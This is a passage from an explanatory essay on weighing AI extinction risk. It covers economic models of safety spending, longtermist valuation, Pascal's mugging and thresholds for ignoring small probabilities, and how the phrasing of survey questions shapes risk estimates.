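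He also ran the calculation 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2%. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. But a third of them gave zero. In Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main case these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, and the product is 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best spending would be zero. Solving his equations without the approximation puts the threshold at a risk of about 0.24%.

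That threshold falls between the two groups' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, so the spending Jones's model supports depends on which group is right. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, far too low to justify any spending in his main case. The AI experts put it at 1.1%, close to his 20-year case, in which the model supports spending about 10% of GDP a year.

The zero comes partly from his assumption that the first dollars spent reduce risk hardly more effectively than later ones. On that assumption, $10 billion of safety research would remove only about 1 part in 4,000 of the removable risk. If the best projects remove much more than that, some would be worth funding even if the risk is low.

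At higher risks, the sums become very large. Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction, even with the least cautious attitude to risk they consider.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of policies rather than a share of GDP. The list includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these policies to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

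The world will have fewer than nine billion people over that decade, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The policies therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the policies pass the test even if it counts only the benefits to them.

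The weakest number is the fall in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by arguing that the policies would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence about this one. If we count only Americans alive today, the policies break even at about 0.077 points, so the margin is thin. But their best guess is a fall of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. They derive the total risk from Ord's high estimates by assuming a constant rate, and acknowledge that the danger from AI may lie mostly beyond the next decade.

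Their budget also shows that spending need not follow the ranking of risks. Ord estimates that AI is the greatest risk, yet AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing disasters as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so the case for them doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. The AI spending would break even if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that kills five billion people during the decade by about 1 in 65,000, which is about a thirtieth of the risk if that risk is 0.05%.

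### How AI's benefits enter the sum

When people decide how much to spend on safety, they take it as given that advanced AI will be built. Whether to build it at all also depends on its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people grow richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

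How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction along the way. If the benefits of wealth diminish faster, as many economic models assume, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, since the loss would be 12% and the gain 10%. Jones says the yearly risks are made up, so the results show how the answer depends on the inputs and are not a recommendation.

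Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than greater wealth does, because years of life gained and years lost are the same kind of good. Jones told Stanford's institute for economic policy (SIEPR) that if AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would end ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. He counts only people who already exist. Also, a gain in average life expectancy doesn't make a gamble acceptable, since most people would not trade a normal life for a 4% chance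 of a very long one.

The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every limit in these models except in the case where people should never start. But even if the benefits justify accepting a risk, that is no reason to leave it higher than necessary. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's *The AI Dilemma* with two options: economic growth without advanced AI and a pause for safety research. Both weaken the case for accepting high risks.

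AI could also reduce other extinction risks, for example by helping to stop pandemics or prevent wars. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger from AI against the other existential risks it might reduce, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be rational. The benefit can't be larger than the risks AI removes, so it matters less if AI is by far the greatest danger. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.09% by 2100. Even if AI eliminated all three immediately, the 0.38% risk from AI itself would leave humanity less likely to survive the century. If the three risks would otherwise have continued at a constant rate, it would take about 340 years without them to make up for the risk from AI.

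The same comparison helps explain why people disagree about delay. Waiting a year improves the odds if safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than the other risks add in that time. For humanity as a whole, the other extinction risks are about 0.001 percentage points a year on the superforecasters' figures, so even slow progress on safety justifies waiting. For a person with 40 years left, ordinary death adds about 2.5 points a year. If the AI risk starts at 0.38%, safety research cannot lower it by 2.5 points, so someone who wanted only to maximise their own expected lifespan would not wait. Bostrom likewise finds that low initial risks favour an immediate launch, and that higher ones usually favour a delay of less than ten years. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he has left out the perspective of minimising existential risk.

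### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often conclude that even slightly reducing the risk is worth more than almost anything else people could do. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) shows that this doesn't follow if the risk stays high.

Let each century of human life have the value *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is

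V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If people survive this century, they gain this century's value, *v*, plus the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r) / r. The total is *v*/*r*. Now suppose they cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of survival rises by *fr*, so the gain is

fr × v / r = fv

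Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the expected future is shorter by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but far from astronomical.

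Cutting the risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Gowers's cut of 0.1 points would be worth half a century of human life if the risk were 0.2% per century, but only six months if it were 20%.

The formula also applies to a single cause of extinction. If AI contributes *a* to the total risk *r* in every century, cutting AI's part by a fraction *f* this century is worth *f* × *v* × (*a*/*r*). For a given *f* and *v*, this value depends only on AI's share of the total risk, so it is the same whether AI contributes 0.4 percentage points of a 0.5% risk or 40 percentage points of a 50% risk.

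Thorstad tries several ways of making the future more valuable and finds in each case that the higher the risk of extinction, the less it is worth to reduce it by a given proportion. If the value of each century grows by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but half as much as the present century when the risk is 20%. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth five-ninths as much as the present century if the risk is 20%.

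A temporary danger changes this. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and then falls for good to a much lower level, *s*. Surviving this century is now worth *v*/*s*, so cutting its risk by a fraction *f* is worth

f × v × (r / s)

If *s* is 0.01%, the gain is 38 times what it would be under constant risk when *r* is 0.38%, and 1,000 times when *r* is 10%. The absolute risk no longer cancels out, so action is more valuable when *r* is higher.

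The effect fades if the danger lasts long, because humanity may well go extinct next century even if it survives this one. The table shows the value Thorstad calculates, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century throughout the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
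| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

### Whether the danger is temporary

The idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Natural hazards don't rule it out, because the strictest survival bound already puts the extinction risk from them at about 0.01% a century or less. The idea depends on whether people will learn to control the dangers they create.

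Thorstad doubts that risk will fall sharply. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. Even if a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have only 20 times as many people to protect, and risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

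Thorstad takes an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people worried about AI and engineered pathogens blame technology. Governments may also spend too little, since each country would rather leave the cost to others. Safety technology can also be dangerous itself. For example, someone could use a system for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards the Earth.

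He leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, which is that a well-designed superintelligence could manage the other dangers and so end the perilous period. If that is right, making AI safe is worth far more than the constant-risk formula implies. If superintelligence instead brings a series of new dangers, the formula may be more accurate.

Critics don't need to be confident that the danger is temporary. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humans a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If someone gives a 1 in 100 chance to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160 centuries, and otherwise assumes that cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, the average is about 1.7 centuries, 17 times the constant-risk value. The reply also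 argues that even a constant risk might be well below the 0.1% a year that some economists assume, which would make the future longer and a given percentage-point cut more valuable.

This averaging is sound if each scenario gets a reasonable probability. But the result depends almost entirely on the most favourable scenario, and some philosophers doubt that people should act on very small probabilities of enormous value. Thorstad's formula is therefore more useful as a warning against assuming astronomical value than as an estimate of what safety work is worth.

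Shulman and Thornley give a practical reason for governments not to base policy on that value. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much, at a cost voters would accept.

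### What follows from the ratio and from the absolute risk

People can choose which risk to work on from the ratio alone if the same effort would remove the same fraction of each, or if the ratio is too large for any realistic difference in effectiveness to matter. To decide whether to work on either, they also need to know how large the risks are. If every extinction risk were a thousand times smaller, the ratios would stay the same, but the lives saved by any given percentage cut would fall a thousandfold.

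The absolute risk alone limits how much a precaution is worth to people alive today. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.38% risk of death would be worth at most $38,000 to an average American, and less if the danger came late in her life or after her death. That is far too much to dismiss, but it doesn't show that AI should take priority over pandemics or nuclear war.

Neither figure shows how much a particular project would lower the risk, whether AI's benefits justify the risk that remains, or how long the danger will last. Two governments could agree that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction and is five times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and still have good reason to spend their next billion dollars differently, for example if one had a promising way to test AI systems and the other had a chance to negotiate a nuclear treaty.

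## Whether some probabilities are too small to act on

Expected-value reasoning sets no probability below which an outcome can be ignored. If the payoff is large enough, an extremely unlikely outcome can outweigh any ordinary good. Philosophers call accepting this result fanaticism, and some critics think the case for worrying about extinction from AI depends on it.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal’s Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty, but even a minute probability multiplied by 3^^^^3 gives more expected deaths than there are atoms in the observable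 universe, so expected value favours paying.

Even if the threat becomes less believable as the number of victims grows, this helps only if its probability falls at least as fast as the number rises, and Yudkowsky doubts that it does. Common formal versions of Occam's razor make a claim less probable the longer its shortest description, but 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write. One commenter on the post objects that refusing to pay might just as easily save the people as kill them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answers that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with so many lives at stake even a tiny imbalance is enough to favor paying. Yudkowsky offers no solution, but writes that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

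In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to reward him by magic the next day. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day of life, and puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The offer's expected value is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. He can't reject the offer by doubting that infinite rewards make sense, because the reward is finite.

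Someone who thinks concern about AI works in the same way could argue as follows:

1. The probability that AI will cause human extinction is tiny.
2. The only reason to act on it is that the loss would be enormous, so that even a tiny probability of it has a large expected cost.
3. The mugging shows that this is not a good enough reason to act.
4. Therefore, people should not make sacrifices to prevent extinction from AI.

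Some arguments for reducing extinction risk depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives, because humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years. Yudkowsky himself has objected to arguing from tiny probabilities like this. People who put the risk from AI at 10% don't need such an argument, but people who put it at 0.38% might, depending on what counts as tiny.

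### Proposed thresholds

Several writers have proposed a probability below which people may ignore an outcome. The philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses some of these thresholds in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because men of that age don't worry about dying that day. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers a far lower threshold, 1 in 2 quadrillion. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests 1 in a million as a cautious limit, since airlines and other industries routinely guard against risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

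The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold and trillions of times Monton's. Fodor's estimate for AI, 0.0005% by 2120, is below Buffon's threshold but above 1 in a million. Grilo's estimate for extinction from all causes, about 1 in 1.3 million over 78 years assuming a constant rate, is just below 1 in a million and far above Monton's threshold. The probability in Bostrom's mugger example is below all of these thresholds.

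But Buffon based his threshold on the risk of death in a single day. Spread evenly over 78 years, a 0.38% risk is about 1 in 7.5 million a day, so by his daily standard extinction from AI would be negligible. The same standard would treat a 56-year-old man's risk of death as negligible each day, even though he will eventually die. A threshold therefore means little without a stated period. For policies on AI, whose effects may last for decades, the period to 2100 is more sensible than a day.

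### The probability of making a difference

Someone deciding whether to give money to AI safety needs to know how likely her gift is to prevent extinction. That chance is usually far smaller than the chance of extinction itself. Suppose $10 billion of safety work would remove a tenth of the 0.38% risk, and each dollar contributes equally. A gift of $10,000 would then have about a 1 in 2.6 billion chance of preventing extinction. That is far below Buffon's threshold but 760,000 times Monton's. The gift would save about three lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

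Voting has the same structure, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on a discussion site for effective altruists, points out. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election in a country of 50 million people, and the better government would be worth $500 to each person. The vote's expected value to the country is then $2,500. Few people think that someone who votes for this reason is a victim of Pascal's mugging, yet the chance that her vote matters is well below both Buffon's threshold and 1 in a million.

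If everyone ignores such small chances, a group can fail to deal with a serious risk. Suppose a million people can each lower the probability of extinction by 1 in a billion with a day's work. Together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points and save 8.3 million lives in expectation. But under Buffon's threshold, none of them has a reason to do the work, because each person's effect is 100,000 times smaller than the threshold.

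One solution is to apply the threshold to a whole series of acts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses seat belts as an example. The risk over a lifetime is about 1 in 100, but spread over 50,000 trips it is only about 1 in 5 million per trip. Someone who ignored risks below 1 in a million would therefore never wear a seat belt if she judged each trip separately. She should instead decide whether to make a habit of wearing one.

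Grouping acts in this way doesn't help the mugger. Votes and car trips add up because each has its own chance of mattering, but if Pascal met a million muggers, all their promises would depend on magic being real. Similarly, the probability that a group prevents extinction from AI can't be higher than the probability that extinction would happen without the group. A large enough group may exceed Buffon's threshold if that probability is 0.38%, but no group can if it is 1 in 10 million.

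### Why every view has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every view about small probabilities has uncomfortable results. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After *n* swaps, the ticket gives 10^*n* years with probability 0.999^*n*.

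| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,570 | 10^5,570 | 0.38% |
| 9,206 | 10^9,206 | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts all 50,000 has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Any view about such choices must therefore have at least one of three features. On a *reckless* view, one should accept the final ticket, and more generally prefer some tiny chance of a vast reward to any guaranteed good. On a *timid* view, one should refuse one of the swaps, however much the devil raises the reward. On a *non-transitive* view, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas concentrate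 on the first two.

Anyone who uses a threshold is timid. A follower of Buffon must refuse the 9,206th swap, and a follower of Monton the 35,215th, although each has accepted every earlier swap on the same terms. Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes timidity look worse. A machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes what happens if it switches on, so that it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This is clearly an improvement. She then repeats the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone with a timid view can still prefer the original machine in a case like this, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

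People can also be timid because they think there is a limit to how good the world can be. On that view, the value of helping people today depends on how well life has gone in distant times and places. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with a happy recorded history, where a few people suspect that historians have hidden a terrible past. If the record is true, the world is already close to the limit and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So timid views can also favour long shots, such as a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

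Reckless views have different problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore prefer another round to whatever she has just won, even though the new round is no better than the first was before she played it. Under weak further assumptions, reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, unless the infinite reward is proved impossible.

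### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless answer. It defines fanaticism as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, having some larger good with that probability is better than having the smaller one for certain. In its main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria or fund research with perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic thinks the research is the better choice.

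Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong, but he argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 0.38% risk is too small to matter. They are a weaker reason to distrust the same feeling about a probability of 1 in 10^100, since no experiment can show the right reaction to it.

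He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences. Like Beckstead and Thomas, he uses a sequence of attractive trades, though he concedes that some people would rather refuse a trade than become fanatics. He adds that people who reject fanaticism must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or reverse their preferences when a choice is scaled up. For example, someone might prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefer saving a billion billion people for certain to a 90% chance of saving twice as many.

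The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small probabilities on practical grounds. He argues that because nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, a rule that lets people ignore impossible outcomes must also let them ignore almost impossible ones. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let people ignore slightly more probable outcomes, and so on until they could ignore everything. Imprecision alone therefore can't justify a threshold, although there may be other reasons for having one.

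Monton argues that maximising expected value works well for someone who makes enough similar bets, but that people live only once, and life is too short to make enough bets when the probabilities are tiny. If Pascal could accept a separate 1 in 10 quadrillion bet every second for 80 years, his chance of ever winning would be only about 1 in 4 million. Wilkinson thinks this matters less in ethics, because many people make decisions that affect the world and their results average out. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of choices. Both replies are more convincing for vaccines or road safety than for AI. The results of work to prevent extinction from AI don't average out in the same way, because none of it will have prevented an extinction if AI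 was never going to kill everyone.

### How discounting can go wrong

The simplest form of discounting ignores every outcome with a probability below a threshold. Its results depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If AI could cause extinction in 100 equally likely ways that together have a 0.38% probability, each has a probability of about 1 in 26,000. Someone using Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore each of them, and so ignore the whole risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this problem is inescapable. Discounting also treats all risks below the threshold as equal. With the same threshold, a technology with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone counts as no worse than one with a 1 in 20 million chance.

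Someone who ignores small probabilities also has trouble with a lottery in which each of a million tickets wins a different prize, because every outcome is improbable but they can't ignore all of them. According to *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to keep leads either to new fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme at each end, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it ignores an outcome at the bottom end if the probability of something at least that bad is below 1 in 10,000. Dividing extinction into 100 types no longer causes it to be ignored, because the probabilities of equally bad outcomes are added together.

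Under this version, Pascal can ignore the mugger's reward because it lies far out at the top end of the range of outcomes. But the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and nearly all of that probability counts, including AI's part. A small contribution to safety also counts, because it slightly lowers the probability of an outcome that isn't in the ignored part of the range. But if the donor looks only at the difference she makes, preventing extinction becomes an extreme outcome with a probability of 1 in 2.6 billion, and she would ignore it.

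Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism. One of the objections she answers is that extinction risks are too improbable to count, which a *Summary* of her paper calls the Low Risks Argument. Her answer is persuasive if one accepts the superforecasters' estimates, but someone who accepts Grilo's estimate of extinction risk from all causes and Buffon's threshold could still ignore the risk, even under tail discounting.

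Tail discounting also remains timid near its threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that a chance of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance of creating one life if the first chance were just below the threshold and the second just above it.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers a further difficulty, the money pump, a series of trades that a person pays to make and that leaves her worse off. Suppose a woman ignores chances below 1 in 10,000. Her ticket gives her a 1 in 10 chance of reaching a second draw, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning $1 million. Her overall chance of winning is 1 in 50,000, so she treats the ticket as worthless and pays $1 to swap it for one that pays $100 if she reaches the second draw. If she reaches it, her original ticket would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning, which she doesn't ignore. That ticket is now worth $200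 in expectation, so she pays another $1 to swap back. She has then paid $2 to hold the ticket she started with. If she doesn't reach the second draw, she has paid $1 for nothing. She could refuse the first swap if she foresaw the second, but Kosonen still considers money pumps of this kind a difficult challenge for the view that small probabilities should be ignored.

### Which estimates the objection affects

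The objection that AI risk is a Pascal's mugging is weak if the risk is 0.38%, and weaker if it is 10%. Both estimates cover the period to 2100, and neither is tiny by any of the proposed thresholds, so a person can reject fanaticism and still take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, writes that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream longtermist projects without also ruling out voting, seat belts and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction ahead of everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

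For lower estimates, a useful test is whether precautions would still be worth their cost if only people alive today counted. This limits the stakes to a fixed number of lives, whereas the mugger can always promise more to make up for a lower probability. Fodor's 0.0005% implies an expected loss of about 41,500 lives, and a risk of 1 in a million implies 8,300. Cheap precautions could be worthwhile at either level without counting future generations. At 1 in a billion, eliminating the whole risk would save about eight lives in expectation, so an expensive programme could be justified only by the value of a vast future. The comparison with the mugging is fair at that level, but few published estimates for AI are that low.

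The objection can apply to particular projects even if the risk from AI is high. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small objective chances, like those in a lottery, from small probabilities that express uncertainty about how the world works. A donor's chance of making a difference through a well-tested safety programme is more like the first kind, because she has evidence that the programme works and is unsure only whether her part will matter. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by contrast, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument for buying it depends on the tiny chance that everyday acts affect humanity's future. Even someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% can refuse, because she has no good evidence that buying the pint would lower the risk rather than raise it.

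## Asking people for a number and telling them one

People give very different numbers for the same risk depending on how researchers ask, so how they ask can determine whether an estimate falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. Readers also draw different conclusions from the same number depending on how writers present it.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. They came largely from Britain and the United States, according to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the tournament. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both answers lie between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

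The researchers then showed the same group a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time they asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100. The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Some accounts give 1 in 30 million, but that is the median for extinction from AI alone, and it is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

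A 2% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 166 million lives, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means an expected loss of about 280. A government might spend a large share of its budget on prevention if it trusted the first answer, but would spend almost nothing if it trusted the second.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few events in daily life are that rare. Someone who says 2% may mean only that extinction is unlikely. But people may not have chosen the lower answers any more carefully. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have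 meant that extinction was at least as unlikely as any example they were shown.

The researchers changed both the form of the answer and the examples at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) comes closer to separating their effects. A risk ladder is a list of hazards in order of probability, which people can use to place an unfamiliar one. In three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of various hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates, and seeing a ladder or a few comparison risks first didn't change that effect. The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events but had less effect on estimates for more common ones. So both changes in the institute's survey probably helped lower the answers, though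 nobody in the ladder experiments estimated the likelihood of anything like human extinction.

Comparisons can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure was about 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved her guess because she knew something about allergies and lightning. Hardly anyone knows enough about extinction from AI to compare it with lightning in the same way.

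Even asking the question may change what people believe. Morris and the institute (2023) note in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but overestimate it when asked to think about it. A survey on extinction could therefore produce alarming numbers from people who had never worried about it before and would not be worried the next day.

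Two commenters on Morris's post suggest simple remedies. One would ask first for the order of magnitude, for example whether the risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and only then for a figure. The other, Vasco Grilo, would ask separately about disasters that leave 10% of people alive, 1%, and so on down. He suspects that many forecasters pictured the death of 99% to 99.99% of humanity, which would leave at least 800,000 survivors, whereas the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors requires the death of 99.99994%.

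### Whether rankings survive better than levels

If people misuse the scale in the same way for every risk, they could still rank the risks correctly while getting the probabilities wrong. The institute's survey fits this idea. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered with "1 in X", even though the "1 in X" estimates were lower by a factor of hundreds of thousands. However, people who picked the lowest number on the list for both questions would have given AI and all causes the same probability, so part of the ratio's stability may come from answers that carried little information.

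In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a period, and 44% said it was at least "somewhat likely". That April, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 US adults a similar question but specified the period. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The rankings were much steadier. Nuclear war came top in both polls and AI came below asteroids, even though YouGov's respondents rated each cause separately and those in the other poll picked the most likely one from a list. In the second poll, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

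So rankings seem to depend less on the form of the question, but they can still be wrong. The American public ranked AI below asteroids, whereas the superforecasters thought AI was 88 times as likely as all natural causes together to end humanity by 2100.

### Whether experts are less affected

By September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on them, since superforecasters regularly work with probabilities and many of the experts had formed a view on AI before the tournament. The superforecasters also gave very small numbers without prompting, even though they answered in percentages. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so they probably chose 0.38% for 2100 deliberately.

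Asking for the risk as "1 in X" could affect superforecasters and experts much less than the public and still lower their answers a lot. If it lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% a thousandfold and the experts' 3% ten thousandfold, both groups would put the risk from AI at around 1 in 300,000. AI Impacts found that AI researchers' answers also shift with the wording of a question, but its survey always asked for a percentage, so it can't show how much "1 in X" would change them.

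Researchers can test different ways of asking for a number by using questions with known answers, such as how many people die from lightning or falling fridges. Karger describes one such experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants when he described it. Also, the best way to ask about lightning may not be the best way to ask about a risk with no historical record.

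### Ratios and percentages on their own

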